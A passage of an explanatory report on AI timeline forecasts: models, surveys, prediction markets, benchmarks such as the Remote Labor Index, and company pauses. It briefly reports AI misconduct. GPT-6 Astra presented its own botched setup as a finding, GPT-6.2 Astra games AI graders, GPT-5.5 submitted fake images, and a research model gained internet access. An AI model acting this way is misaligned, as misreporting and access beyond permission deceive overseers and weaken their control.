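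The largest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the doubling. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI alone had produced a speedup of 1.7 times (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

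They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent, faster pace of progress, with no further speedup | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
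| Uplift per capability point | The growing speedup from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software progress that keeps accelerating on its own | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per capability point, the December date relies on staff reports being accurate, and the July date relies on the assumption that AI contributed almost nothing a year ago and that the whole speedup has come since. Davidson's model gives its date only if software progress can keep accelerating itself, and the evidence on AI research has not settled whether it can.

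The group published its forecast of February 2027 only three months before that date. To get the date, the forecasters ran the model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs in which AI's speedup reached 1.7 by November. Most of those runs were already accelerating steeply. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than growth in the typical run they had first kept.

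### How far the dates rest on one assessment

Almost every row of that table uses data about Anthropic. The staff reports and the graph of automation levels come from the company itself. The filtered model depends directly on METR's assessment, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted parts of it. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

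METR said it would not be surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3. Applying the same 80% share to that figure gives a speedup from AI of about 1.2, the value the forecasters assigned to May in the stricter version of the model. If the low figure is right, AI research in November was six months behind that version, and the later milestones would probably slip by more than six months because growth would also have been slower.

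When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and a rough measurement then suggests that it happened, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. A forecaster who had trusted the model in August had grounds to lean toward the low end of METR's range. The group instead kept the estimate and looked for faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusion about where they were. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly because the subject was urgent and that the analysis might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

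In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He had first written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then became less comfortable with it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. All other causes, including AI, would then together need to speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6 to reach METR's total of 2.

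Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI really made each researcher seven times faster, he calculates, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model and the answer leaves out whatever speedup it provided, but that omission is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.3 and seven.

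His most important objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats this as one more stage of AI research, which AI researchers could presumably complete quickly. People who expect later dates often think the step requires data from other fields, which takes time to collect however clever the researchers are. METR examined only AI research, so its report doesn't support either side of that disagreement. The group's forecast of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 is therefore less well supported than its forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

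The forecasters have reasons to lean toward early dates. People who join a group that studies rapid AI progress are likely to find it plausible already, and the November update argues for an urgent pause in frontier development, which an early date helps to justify. But Kokotajlo's revisions are some evidence against simple bias. His forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and the group published its reasons each time.

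### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of published AI researchers cover a much wider group, including many who do not work on general-purpose models. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date for a 50% chance was 2047, and respondents gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027.

The 2023 answers are now mostly of historical interest, and they were inconsistent even then. According to 80,000 Hours, the respondents gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task better than people by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Since AI research is one of those tasks, the second probability should have been at least as high as the first. The answers also depended on whether AI Impacts asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or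 in what year it would become likely to a given degree.

AI researchers' knowledge of the technology does not make them good at forecasting it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that it is hard to tell whose probabilities to trust because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself.

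### Expert panels and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when.

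The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047. Headlines that report 2050 as the experts' date leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and an even chance only in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The question's wording may also make the dates somewhat later, since the panel would have to recognize AGI after it existed.

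The panel also forecast METR's time horizons and expected their growth to slow after 2026. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, which implies a doubling only about every three years after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

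Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of long tasks or chips. The forecasts still look more like separate guesses than a single view of how AI will develop, so the 2050 date deserves less weight. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting near-term events with plenty of precedent, but that skill may not carry over to a new technology decades ahead. Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did.

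### Prediction platforms

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two long-running questions on general AI. At some point after May 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" system and November 2030 for the first "general" system. About 1,900 people had answered the second question, and together they put a 25% chance on March 2028 or earlier and a 25% chance on October 2036 or later.

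The forecast moved to November 2030 only recently. Anthony (2020) opened the question on general AI in January 2020, when the median forecast was about 50 years away. The median was June 2033 in October 2025 and still 2033 in February 2026. It had moved two years later over the year to that February, so the platform's users have revised their forecasts in both directions.

The definition makes the date hard to use. A general system has to meet four conditions, one of which involves handling objects with a robot. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict for anyone interested in office work or research, because robotics lags behind. It also considers it too lax, because none of the conditions requires long independent work or original scientific ideas. A system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

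Metaculus forecasters also estimated how long superintelligence will take to arrive after weakly general AI, and their median answer was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the supposedly less advanced general system. The comparison is rough, because medians do not add exactly and fewer than a fifth as many people answered the superintelligence question. But the order also makes sense if forecasters expect software to become superintelligent before robots become dexterous.

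Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and those who choose AI questions tend to be unusually interested in AI. The same is true of the people who took the AI Futures Project's forecasting survey for 2025. Their median forecast for when AI would beat humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

### Company leaders

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has repeatedly shortened his forecast for AGI, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. In April 2026 he said AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029.

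Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is easier to achieve. The Chinese report attributes part of his confidence to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. Success there is good evidence that AI can speed up science, but it doesn't help much in predicting when a general system will arrive, because a system that predicts how molecules bind to proteins is narrow.

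Sam Altman of OpenAI set a lower bar in October 2025, when he said the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to a TechCrunch headline listed on Anthony's question page. OpenAI could meet that goal long before it would choose to do without human scientists, because a system that works well beside them would be enough. Early in 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

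Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models and research plans that outsiders don't, so their forecasts reflect information that no survey can. But they also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of rapid progress, and people who doubted that promise would have been less likely to start or run these companies. The wording of their forecasts also makes it hard to hold them to account. Hassabis gave a range of dates but no probability, so if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029, he could fairly say that he never called it certain.

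### Skeptics

Few skeptics give a date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, argued in May 2026 that forecasters who extend METR's trend commit the "trillion pound baby fallacy", which is like expecting a baby that doubles in weight in its first few months to keep doubling until college. Marcus considers AI very good at coding but sees no reason to think it is close to fully general. He expected Mythos to score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how much paid online work an AI can complete.

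The baby example is a good reason not to extend any trend indefinitely, but it does not show when this one will slow. A forecast of month-long software tasks requires only three or four more doublings of task length, whereas one of the posts Marcus mocks projected horizons several hundred times the age of the universe.

*On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more specific forecast. In the comments, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The post's forecast is compatible with several others that sound much more optimistic. For example, the Metaculus median for general AI falls ten months after that date, so someone who accepts it should think the post is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

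Selection affects skeptics too. A commentator known for doubting AI has a reputation to protect, much as a company leader has a share price to protect. Skeptics who name no date can't be proven wrong when a particular date passes, and it is hard to tell whether they mean five years or 50.

### The forecasts side by side

| Who | Milestone | Date and probability | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 50% by November 2027 | August 2026 |
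| Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | 50% by January 2030 | August 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI (all human cognitive abilities) | Late 2028 to late 2029, no probability | October 2026 |
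| Sam Altman | "Legitimate AI researcher" | By 2028, no probability | October 2025 |
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | 50% by September 2027 | 2026, after May |
| Metaculus users | General AI, including robotics | 50% by November 2030 | 2026, after May |
| AI Futures Project survey participants | AI better at every cognitive task | 50% by 2030 | Survey for 2025 |
| *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* | AGI | Not before 2030 | 2025 or later |
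| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | AGI (90th-percentile professional) | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Every task, better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 2023 |

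Many of the forecasts that seem to conflict are about different milestones. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder, Altman's for an AI researcher and Metaculus's for general AI could all be right, because a company may automate its programming years before any machine can do the job of a plumber or a diplomat.

The AI Futures Project and the expert panel really do disagree about how fast AI will progress. TED-AI requires more skill than the panel's version of AGI, so it should come later if the two groups agreed about progress. But the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's conditions on price and recognition might account for a few years of this gap, and so might the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel also answered six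 months before METR's report on Anthropic. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement over whether automated AI research will quickly produce AI that is good at everything else.

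## Reasons to expect a slower arrival

Many people who expect broad autonomy to arrive late also expect AI models to keep improving quickly. They doubt that better models will soon become agents that do varied work with little supervision. Organizations change slowly, models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, and small errors can ruin a long job. Companies and governments may also deliberately slow development. In 2026, researchers tested parts of this argument on work people do for a living.

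### Rapid progress, slow adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organizational change than on the models' abilities. They published the article to announce STABL, a research nonprofit they founded on this view.

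Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. New drugs have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks, so superintelligence might not cure nearly all diseases as rapidly as some people predict. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would still wait eight years instead of 12. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed, however. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and they criticize people who defend existing institutions for their own sake.

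Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying argument in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In their view, a technology can take decades to spread after its invention, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it.

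In the 2026 article, Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In the first results from CRUX, their project for testing agents on long, messy tasks, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. METR's finding that models design poor evaluations is consistent with this gap.

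People who expect a fast arrival can accept much of this, because the argument about institutions is more about AI's effects than its abilities. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 while hospitals and courts still work much as they do now. Software also spreads faster than electric motors did, partly because customers don't have to rebuild factories to use it. Anthropic, for example, changed Claude Code's default from manual approval to automatic checks. But institutions can limit an agent's autonomy. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every prescription, an agent that prescribes there will stay under supervision however good it becomes.

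### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

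The graders judged the models' work against requirements they would also apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete, since the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

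Some of the mistakes were failures of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced one too cluttered to read easily.

Hong reported on newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar scores on Epoch's capabilities index, so the index did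 not predict the 17-point gap between them here.

The trend gives some support to those who expect broader autonomy soon. In an earlier trial by Epoch's Anson Ho, AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the graders were equally strict in both rounds, the leading Claude model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained none. Because an organization can hand over a task only once the results are good enough to use, several more tasks could reach that point in quick succession.

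Another reply is that ordinary office work is the wrong place to look for AI's impact. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this impact is very uneven and that tests should concentrate on the fields where frontier models matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and deliberately leaves out industries such as real estate. This is a sensible way to look for AI's earliest large effects, but it can't settle the forecast of wide autonomy, because that forecast is also about how many kinds of work agents can do and the benchmark leaves out most of them.

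### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and were worth more than $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

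The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index came out in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the July 2026 scores were 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would still have been 14.6%.

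These scores are far lower than time horizons would suggest. METR's 50% time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Fable 5, a later model, satisfied the graders on fewer than one in six freelance projects, although half of the projects took a professional less than 12 hours. The comparison is rough because many of the projects require visual skills and specialist design software. But it supports Thompson's (2026) warning, in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, against reading METR's chart as a measure of AI's ability to take over all jobs. 新智元 adds that on this index, unlike in programming, the time a project takes people does not predict how hard it is for AI.

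The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% took about eight months, and the odds of an acceptable result grew about 7.5-fold. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete half the projects acceptably by early 2027 and 90% by autumn 2027. This extrapolation is weak because it rests on only two scores, and better models account for only part of the gain. The July agents worked in pairs. One did the project, and the other inspected the files as a demanding client would and sent the work back with criticisms. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

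Even with the pairing and the larger budget, the gain is just as useful to a customer. The $150 limit is well below the projects' average value of about $600. Newer models have come out since July, so the best agents can probably do better now, but Fable 5 still failed at more than four-fifths of the projects.

### Sudden surges or steady gains

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used thousands of real-world tasks to test whether AI capabilities improve smoothly, in a "rising tide", or suddenly, in "crashing waves". In a crashing wave, a model might fail at almost every task of some kind and its successors succeed at almost all of them a few years later. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) reports that capabilities were improving quickly but mostly smoothly, and that crashing waves were the exception.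 This finding weakens one explanation that forecasters who expect wide autonomy soon could give for low scores on ordinary work, which is that capability arrives in surges.

Under METR's formula, both patterns can occur at the same speed of progress. With the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5, a model's chance of completing a task of a given length rises from 10% to 90% after about 7.7 doublings of the time horizon. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over two and a half years. If the slope were half as steep, meaning that success depended half as much on task length, the same rise would take over five years, and agents would start to succeed occasionally much earlier.

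The MIT result therefore makes it less likely that AI will take over a whole occupation without warning. Workers and employers would see partial successes first, and companies would have longer to adapt. The result does not by itself put wide autonomy far in the future, since gradual improvement across many tasks can still be fast. People who expect faster progress can also argue that tasks across the whole economy are a poor guide to AI research. They can point to the steeper pattern METR has measured on software work, and to AI research as the place where better AI would first speed up further research.

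### How errors add up, and how checking helps

An agent can work unsupervised only if it rarely makes mistakes that go uncorrected. The agent from the first section, which gets each step right 99% of the time and corrects none of its mistakes, completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. It would complete a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts.

Now suppose the agent checks every step and repeats it until the result passes. Let c be the share of mistakes that the check catches, and assume that it never rejects correct work. The chance that an accepted step is wrong is then:

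0.01 × (1 − c) / (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − c))

The fraction is the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes, divided by the chance that an attempt passes, whether right or wrong.

| Share of mistakes caught | Success on a 100-step job | Success on a 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A check that catches 90% of mistakes lets an agent take on a job about ten times as long with almost the same chance of success. Repeating the whole job is less dependable, because someone must recognize the successful attempt, and agents tend to fail the same tasks again.

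Programmers can catch many mistakes by running tests, so c can be high in software. In work that is harder to test, the misunderstanding that caused an error may also keep the agent from noticing it. GPT-6 Astra could have inspected its failed experiment many times without finding the fault, because it mistook the failures for a discovery. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

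The Center for AI Safety tested how reliable such grading is by replacing the human graders of the Remote Labor Index with AI. The AI graders gave GPT-5.5 a score nearly three times too high. At that rate, almost two-thirds of the projects they accepted would have disappointed a client. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. The AI graders still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so they may help people choose between agents even when they can't certify finished work.

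An AI's success at a job can depend as much on how easily it can recover from errors as on how long the job is. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which a player makes a long series of connected choices. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The harder setting requires better play, and it probably also leaves less room to recover from a bad choice. Some steps in real work, such as making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, leave no room to recover from a mistake.

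Marcus argues that recent gains owe much to code interpreters and other verification tools, which work best in coding and mathematics and may help less elsewhere. Those who expect faster progress can reply that a gain from better checking is as useful as any other. Having agents criticize each other's work apparently helped even on freelance projects, where no program could score the result. The price of running models also falls each year, so developers can afford more checks, though these won't help if they all miss the same mistake.

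### Driverless cars

Even a capable system such as a driverless car can work without supervision only where regulators allow it. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

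California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody crashed or was hurt. The company then suspended driverless freeway rides across the United States for the second time that year, but its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

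The cars were as capable on November 12 as on November 10, but they were allowed to operate in fewer places. Regulators acted on a few unusual failures despite a good average record. This is reasonable for a fleet that runs the same software, because a fault in one car may be present in all of them. An AI agent that thousands of companies use has the same weakness. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case where protecting the status quo hinders progress, so they don't regard every such restriction as wise.

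Driverless cars are a good guide to what may happen with agents in medicine, banking or public services, but a poor guide to agents that write code inside an AI company. A car on a public road needs the state's permission and can kill a stranger within seconds, whereas a company can run an agent on its own computers without asking anyone. People who expect broader autonomy soon can also point to how far Waymo has already come under the restrictions on driverless cars.

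### Deliberate delay

AI companies also began to delay their own work in 2026. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

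OpenAI's pauses were shorter. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

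Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so researchers can still find better algorithms for the eventual training run. Other companies also don't have to postpone their own training. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but even a delay several times longer could make no difference to a forecast given in years.

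Even a complete halt would have to last much longer than these pauses to change the forecasts substantially. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-week halt at every company would delay progress by less than half of one doubling period. Progress could then resume at its old rate, or faster for a while if developers had saved up ideas and chips.

The pauses matter more as precedents, because two leading companies have shown that they will interrupt valuable work for safety reasons. A serious accident could lead them or a government to halt work for much longer. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so anyone who thinks a long pause is likely should expect a later date, even if they agree with the group about the technology. People who expect a faster arrival reply that a company that stops alone risks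 losing its lead, and that rivals in several countries would struggle to agree on a joint halt and verify it.

### Why AI research may not have to wait

The most important reply from people who expect a faster arrival is that AI research does not depend on wide adoption. An AI company develops the agents, employs the researchers who use them and owns the code they work on. It doesn't have to get a hospital's approval, win a client's trust or train millions of workers. If agents sped up research inside a few companies, capabilities could improve very quickly while most of the economy was still learning to use earlier models.

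Reliability is also less of an obstacle in AI research. A failed experiment on a small model wastes some computing time, but researchers can repeat it. Many results can be measured numerically, for example by loss or running time, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the few that work. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI was already speeding up the company's progress considerably, which did not require institutions such as hospitals to change how they work.

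The newsletter Latent Space tested GPT-6 Astra in September on every practical task its writers could think of and counted it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". It also reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Neither description implies much broader autonomy, however, because an intern has a supervisor and much of engineering consists of carrying out a plan that someone else has chosen.

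Agents did badly when they had to find the research idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that asked agents to invent a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers. The agents had never seen the paper, which presented a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

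This was one technique in an early version of the test, so it can't show how agents would do across AI research. AI companies also don't need agents to match a particular paper, because they could make rapid progress from many small improvements, with people choosing the direction. Owen and Bye accept that AI can already do relevant software engineering, create datasets and improve a well-defined score. But a company that relied on agents alone would also need them to find new ideas and judge which results to believe, and the rejected CRUX papers and Epoch's trials suggest they can't yet do this dependably.

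A company that fully automated AI research might still need data from other fields before its agents could run a clinic or manage a construction project. Hospitals, employers and regulators control much of the access to that data and to places to test the agents. Very capable AI might need far fewer examples than today's models, or learn enough from simulations. Otherwise, AI research could speed up years before agents become reliable across most other kinds of work.

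## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI models would improve, but they correctly expected that economic output and employment would barely change so soon. Forecasts of very fast progress have a mixed record. In 2025, some of the forecasters who made them changed their predicted dates to later ones, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again.

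### Benjamin Todd's scores

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters, the general public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself, and covered topics such as benchmark scores, revenue and the use of AI at work. For his own formal forecasts, he also checked whether the result fell within the range he had given.

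Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and they did so only slightly.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
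| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution by AI of a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

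Todd forecast FrontierMath scores in August 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He was more optimistic than most of its members, but he did not expect a score of 90% or more until about 2030.

He gives two main reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between that and the older, slower trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Even on the odds scale, his FrontierMath forecast was far off, since the odds at 94% are about 33 times the odds at 32%, or about five doublings.

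The mathematics forecast in the table comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. The survey covered problems like the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. AI appears to have solved one of them less than two years later. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

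Not all earlier forecasts underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Participants were also about right on machine learning research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. The participants had chosen to take a survey about AI and were forecasting only a year ahead, which probably made them more accurate. Still, their median for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later.

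Forecasters who expected slower change were the most accurate about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

### Ajeya Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach just under 20 hours by December. She added a few hours because growth might have sped up.

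By March 5, Cotra considered her earlier forecast much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and ten months of the year remained. She also pointed out that agents had built a web browser and a compiler from very detailed specifications, jobs that would take people weeks or months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could create tasks long enough to measure it.

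The figure reported in November, about one working week (roughly 40 hours), is well above Cotra's January median and well below her March guess. But METR measured it on a new set of tasks, so it is only a rough test of either forecast. Cotra had also wondered whether time horizons would still be meaningful at such lengths, because people can usually divide a project of several weeks into smaller jobs.

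She had made ten other forecasts in January, which she scored in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an article on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five fields, she had chosen an easier task, which she gave about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year, and a harder one, which she gave about a 20% chance.

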